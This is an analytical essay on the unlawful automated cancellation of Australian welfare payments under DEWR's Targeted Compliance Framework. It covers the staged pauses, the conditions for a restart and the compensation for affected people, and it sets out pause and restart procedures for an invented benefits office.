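If losing a month's income does three times as much harm as the money saved does good, the office should pause once the chance of unlawfulness exceeds one in four. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold falls to one in ten. This rule is rough because some people would have lost their payments under a proper decision too, which raises the threshold somewhat. It still supports the Ombudsman's view of March 2024, when unlawfulness had become almost certain. The answer for September 2023 depends on how seriously DEWR took the first warning.

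### A pause with gaps

DEWR's secretary used the power to pause penalties in July 2024, but only for one kind. Pauses on the other kinds followed over the next eight months.

| Date | What DEWR paused |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2024 | Cancellations for persistent failures |
| 24 September 2024 | Cancellations for not reconnecting with employment services within four weeks |
| 5 March 2025 | Cancellations for leaving a job or losing it through misconduct |
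| 6 March 2025 | One- and two-week reductions for persistent failures |

The last of these is the hardest to explain, because the change from "must" to "may" gave officials the same discretion over reductions as over cancellations. A list of every function that depended on the old wording would have included both.

The September pause was also incomplete. Deloitte found that another 45 people lost their payments under the reconnection rule after DEWR had decided to stop applying it. DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes and introduced daily manual checks. Before the pause, officials and software had cancelled more than 80,000 payments a year under this rule, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), a joint statement by five welfare, legal and disability groups. At that rate, about 20,000 a quarter,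 the pause probably stopped 99.8 per cent of cancellations, but it should have stopped all of them.

One possible reason is that the software had no off switch. DEWR told the Ombudsman that it was manually pausing cancellations for persistent failures. If the reconnection pause worked the same way, staff had to intercept every cancellation the system tried to make. Adding a switch quickly would also have been risky. Deloitte describes thousands of lines of duplicated and conflicting code, and DEWR's repairs to two earlier faults, released in August and September 2023, had introduced a third that wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people.

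The pause also did not restore most people's payments, because providers and software could still suspend them for missed tasks. In 2023–24, the last financial year before the pause, 1,373,295 of these suspensions affected 734,220 people. A suspended person generally stays unpaid until they reconnect or the provider accepts their reason. Pausing the cancellation that would have followed keeps their claim open but does not restart their payments.

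The agencies also did not update their letters and guidance in time. A Services Australia letter dated 7 February 2025 warned that another failure could end the recipient's payment, seven months after DEWR had stopped such cancellations. DEWR did not publicly announce the change in July 2024, and it did not brief the Ombudsman until 27 November.

### A stop procedure for the invented office

The invented office fixes its triggers before it needs them.

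| Trigger | What pauses | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal adviser sees at least a one-in-four chance that a function is unlawful | That function and every other that depends on the same rule | Same day |
| A payment stops on a data match alone, even once | All automatic payment stops | Immediately |
| A change in law, forms or data takes effect without the legal adviser's signed test | Every function that uses it | Same day |
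| Auditor finds 6 or more misrouted applications in 300 automatic approvals, then 4 or more in a second 300 | Automatic approval | 3 working days |
| Five complaints in a month turn out to have one cause in the router | The rule responsible | 2 working days |

The auditor takes a second sample because a needless pause is expensive. By chance alone, the first sample would contain six or more misrouted applications in about one month in 60, and the second would contain four or more about one time in seven. Both would happen together, causing a needless pause, about once in 35 years. If misrouting trebled, the second sample would confirm the alarm about 85 per cent of the time. Six caseworkers would need almost three days to check the second sample, at 20 minutes a case.

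The independent official who receives the auditor's and the legal adviser's results can pause any function without asking anyone else, and a deputy covers holidays. Both the official and the legal adviser must sign to restart it, so that stopping is always easier than restarting. Within a week of a pause, the official must tell the ombudsman and publish a notice.

The office also needs a list of everything a pause may have to cover, and a way of working without each item.

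| Function | Manual mode | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | Caseworkers approve from a one-page checklist; anyone still waiting on day 6 gets a provisional payment | 300 applications a day |
| Referral to investigation | Applications go to caseworkers, who may refer one if they name the evidence | 50 a day |
| Data match | Caseworkers rely on the applicant's own documents | A longer check in doubtful cases |
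| Markers sent to other bodies | Staff send no new markers and withdraw any that came from the faulty rule | One message per recipient |
| Letters, website and staff guidance | Correspondence staff hold every letter that mentions a paused step | A daily list to read |

Caseworkers now handle 150 applications a day. A pause on referrals adds a third to their work, and a pause on automatic approvals triples it. At their current pace, five days of the second pause would leave 1,500 applications waiting, which is ten days' normal output. The checklist therefore has to be short. The extra work takes about four people if each application takes five minutes, and 17 if each takes 20 minutes.

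The office can only find out whether four people are enough by trying, so once a quarter, on a quiet morning, it switches off one function and does that work by hand. Like the tests before launch, a rehearsal can expose a design fault but will rarely reveal a small leak, where a few cases still get through the pause. If a pause let through as few cases as Australia's did, 20 planted cases would have about a 4 per cent chance of revealing the leak. During a real pause, the auditor therefore counts every action the paused function has taken each day and treats even one as an alarm.

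### The cost of pausing too readily

The Targeted Compliance Framework is meant to ensure that benefits go to people who meet the conditions and not to those who refuse. Deloitte treats this as part of what sustains public trust in the welfare system. During a pause, some people keep payments they would lawfully have lost, and others may take their obligations less seriously, though nobody has measured how many.

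The direct cost of the July 2024 pause was small compared with the harm of taking a month's income from someone already below the poverty line. The average loss for which DEWR later recommended compensation was about A$1,440. At 36 cancellations a month, continuing to pay cost at most about A$53,000 a month, even if every cancellation would have been lawful.

Other pauses are disruptive and may harm claimants. In the invented office, each day without automatic approval makes about 300 people wait, nearly all of whom the router would have paid correctly. Pausing everything at the first alarm would also teach staff to treat alarms as a nuisance. It is better to pause one function quickly than to pause the whole router after hesitating.

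### When to start again

In August 2025, DEWR accepted all the recommendations in the Ombudsman's first report. In its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR promised not to resume reductions or cancellations until it could clearly demonstrate that the process behind them was lawful. This is the right principle, but it does not specify who has to be convinced or by what evidence.

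A year later the secretary, Simon Duggan, announced a staged restart in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. The first stage depended on assurance work, system tests, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards. On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed cancellations under the reconnection rule and suspensions for refusing suitable work. It expects to resume the remaining functions in early 2027, once people rather than software make the decisions that require judgement. Duggan told a Senate committee in June that these need longer because of the changes to IT systems, procedures and staff training, Shepparton News reported.

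The five groups behind the Antipoverty Centre's statement opposed the restart. They said that DEWR had not shown how its new process would prevent unlawful decisions, and that callers to its helpline routinely waited more than three hours. They want to abolish the framework, so they would probably have objected to any restart. But their complaint about safeguards is hard to dismiss, because the Digital Protections Framework, which the 2022 law also required DEWR to establish, was still a draft when the cancellations resumed. This set of rules covers matters such as natural justice, privacy and freedom from bias in digital services. DEWR had deferred it in 2023 to keep it consistent with government-wide work on automated decisions.

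DEWR has a reasonable case for starting with the reconnection rule. Its known fault was in a timer, which engineers can test far more conclusively than whether officials actually use their judgement. But this rule produced the most cancellations, and it was the one that let some through during the pause. At the old rate, it would produce about 1,500 a week. Duggan's conditions did not include a weekly cap like the one HMRC used when it restarted its child benefit checks.

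The invented office sets four conditions for a restart:

1. The legal adviser has linked every rule in the new version to the law that authorises it and has watched staff use each choice the law gives them.
2. The new version has handled at least 299 past cases in a test system without a mistake. These include cases that the old version got right, because a repair can break something that worked.
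3. For two weeks, the new version has run alongside the staff without affecting anyone, and the auditor has examined every disagreement.
4. The office has a complete list of the people the old version may have harmed, and money to repair their cases.

The first condition matters because testers usually compare software with its specification. Deloitte examined three sets of faults that had affected 1,326 people in the Australian system and attributed two of them to the system's original design, meaning the code did what its designers had asked. Once the conditions are met, the router handles 50 of the day's 500 applications, and the official raises that number only after staff have decided most of the first 50.

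The fourth condition stops an office from resuming penalties while it still does not know whom the earlier ones harmed. It does not require the office to finish the repairs first, since that could take years. DEWR resumed the reconnection cancellations the same month it began inviting people to claim for earlier ones.

### Repairing 964 people's cases

DEWR began writing to the 964 people in June 2025, more than three years after the first unlawful cancellation. It decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion lawfully. It argued that Australia's compensation scheme for defective administration required it to establish each person's actual loss.

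| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Lost a payment unlawfully | 964 |
| Recommended for compensation from DEWR's own records | 603 |
| Asked for more information | 361 |
| Replied | 54 |
| Recommended after replying | 37 |
| Recommended after DEWR searched its records again | 11 |
| Not recommended by 1 December 2025 | 313 |

By that date, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. DEWR deserves credit for finding almost two thirds of the cases without asking anyone to fill in a form.

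The Commonwealth Ombudsman nevertheless found the process neither fair nor reasonable, because it made people search for old evidence to correct the agencies' mistake. DEWR's first letter did not say when or why the cancellation had happened. The letter announcing compensation did not state the amount. Anyone with further losses, such as a late fee or interest on a loan, had to make a separate claim, and nobody had done so by December.

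Of the 54 people who replied to the request for information, 37 (69 per cent) received a recommendation. If the 307 who did not reply had equally good cases, about 210 of them missed out. The true number is probably lower, since people with good evidence are more likely to send it, but not replying is only weak evidence that someone lost nothing. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, compared with an average of 16 per cent of people using providers. Of those affected, 24 per cent had a recorded difficulty such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy.

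DEWR's reasoning is coherent. If an official would have cancelled the payment anyway, the unlawful procedure arguably left the person no worse off, and public money should not compensate for losses that did not occur. The weakness is that no official ever made the decision, so reviewers had to guess years later what one would have decided. When the file held too little information for a guess, the person whose payment had stopped bore the consequences.

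### Case by case or in bulk

The alternative is to pay everyone under a common rule. The Ombudsman's first report had suggested that the agencies consider such large-scale remediation to make repairs simpler and faster.

Bulk payment is cheaper than individual review when *c* > *r* × *P*, where *c* is the cost of reviewing one case, *r* is the share of people whom a review would rightly refuse, and *P* is the average payment. Each review costs *c* and saves *r* × *P* on average.

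In DEWR's first round, *r* was at most 313 out of 964, or 32 per cent, and *P* was about A$1,440, so *r* times *P* was at most about A$467. Also paying the 313 people who were refused would have cost about A$450,000. At an assumed A$70 an hour for staff time, bulk payment would have been cheaper if the reviews, letters, second searches and disputes averaged more than about seven hours a person. DEWR's reviews may have taken less than that. But if half of the refusals were wrong, the break-even point falls to a little over three hours, before counting the benefit of paying people sooner.

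Bulk payment works best when everyone has lost roughly the same amount, as here, where each cancellation cost about four weeks' benefit. When losses vary, a single sum overpays most people and leaves those with the worst losses short. An office can combine the two methods by paying the common part immediately and including a short form for other losses in the same letter. The Ombudsman preferred to ask about all losses before deciding the amount, which avoids a second step but keeps people waiting for money the office already knows it owes.

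### The wider cancellations

The 964 people may be only a small share of those affected. In late September 2024, DEWR found that its software had been starting the four-week reconnection period too soon. The period should start when a person learns that they must reconnect, but the software counted from an earlier notice, which gave people about two days less to reconnect. In September 2025, Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy group that represents community legal centres, estimated that around 310,000 people had lost their payments unlawfully. DEWR calls the decisions "potentially incorrect", but it now offers compensation for them.

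DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* covers reconnection cancellations from 7 December 2020 to the end of 2025 and, from April 2022, cancellations for refusing or losing work. The list of eligible decisions omits the one- and two-week reductions, although officials should have had the same discretion over those. DEWR began sending invitations to claim in October 2026 and aims to assess each claim within 90 days.

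The new process addresses several of the Ombudsman's criticisms. Under DEWR's *Principles of compensation*, staff send an invitation when they are unsure whether someone is eligible, explain which cancellation it concerns and when it happened, and try not to ask for information the department already holds. People can claim all their losses at once. A written statement is usually enough for the lost benefit itself and for other financial losses of up to A$250. DEWR also funds Economic Justice Australia to coordinate help for claimants.

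The process is less generous than the first in one respect, because everyone now has to claim. In the first round, 603 people received a recommendation without applying. Only 15 per cent of the people DEWR asked for information in that round replied. At that rate, about 46,500 of 310,000 people would claim and more than 260,000 would not. The easier form and the legal centres' help should raise the rate, but no results are available yet.

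A good reason not to pay all 310,000 people the same amount is that their losses probably differed. A person who reconnects in time gets back pay for the whole suspension, so someone who would have reconnected in the two missing days lost up to four weeks' money and had to apply again. But someone who had already found a job and did not intend to return probably lost nothing.

DEWR could still pay people automatically in the clearest cases, without a form. Its records should show who contacted a provider or applied again within days of the cancellation, and those people very likely lost money because of the timer. DEWR already uses its data to identify whom to invite, and it could use the same data to make these payments. The claims process would remain for people whose losses the records cannot show.

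The invented office would also group the people it had harmed. Suppose the router's rule about unexplained income gaps ran for three months and wrongly sent 600 people to investigation. The audit trail lists everyone that version of the router referred, and rerunning their applications through the corrected version identifies the 600. Of these, 420 eventually received their money, but late, so the office sends each a fixed sum for the delay without waiting for a claim. Investigators refused another 120, and a caseworker from a different team decides those applications again, using the original filing dates. The other 60 withdrew. The record doesn't show whether they were entitled to the benefit or gave up, so someone has to telephone and ask.
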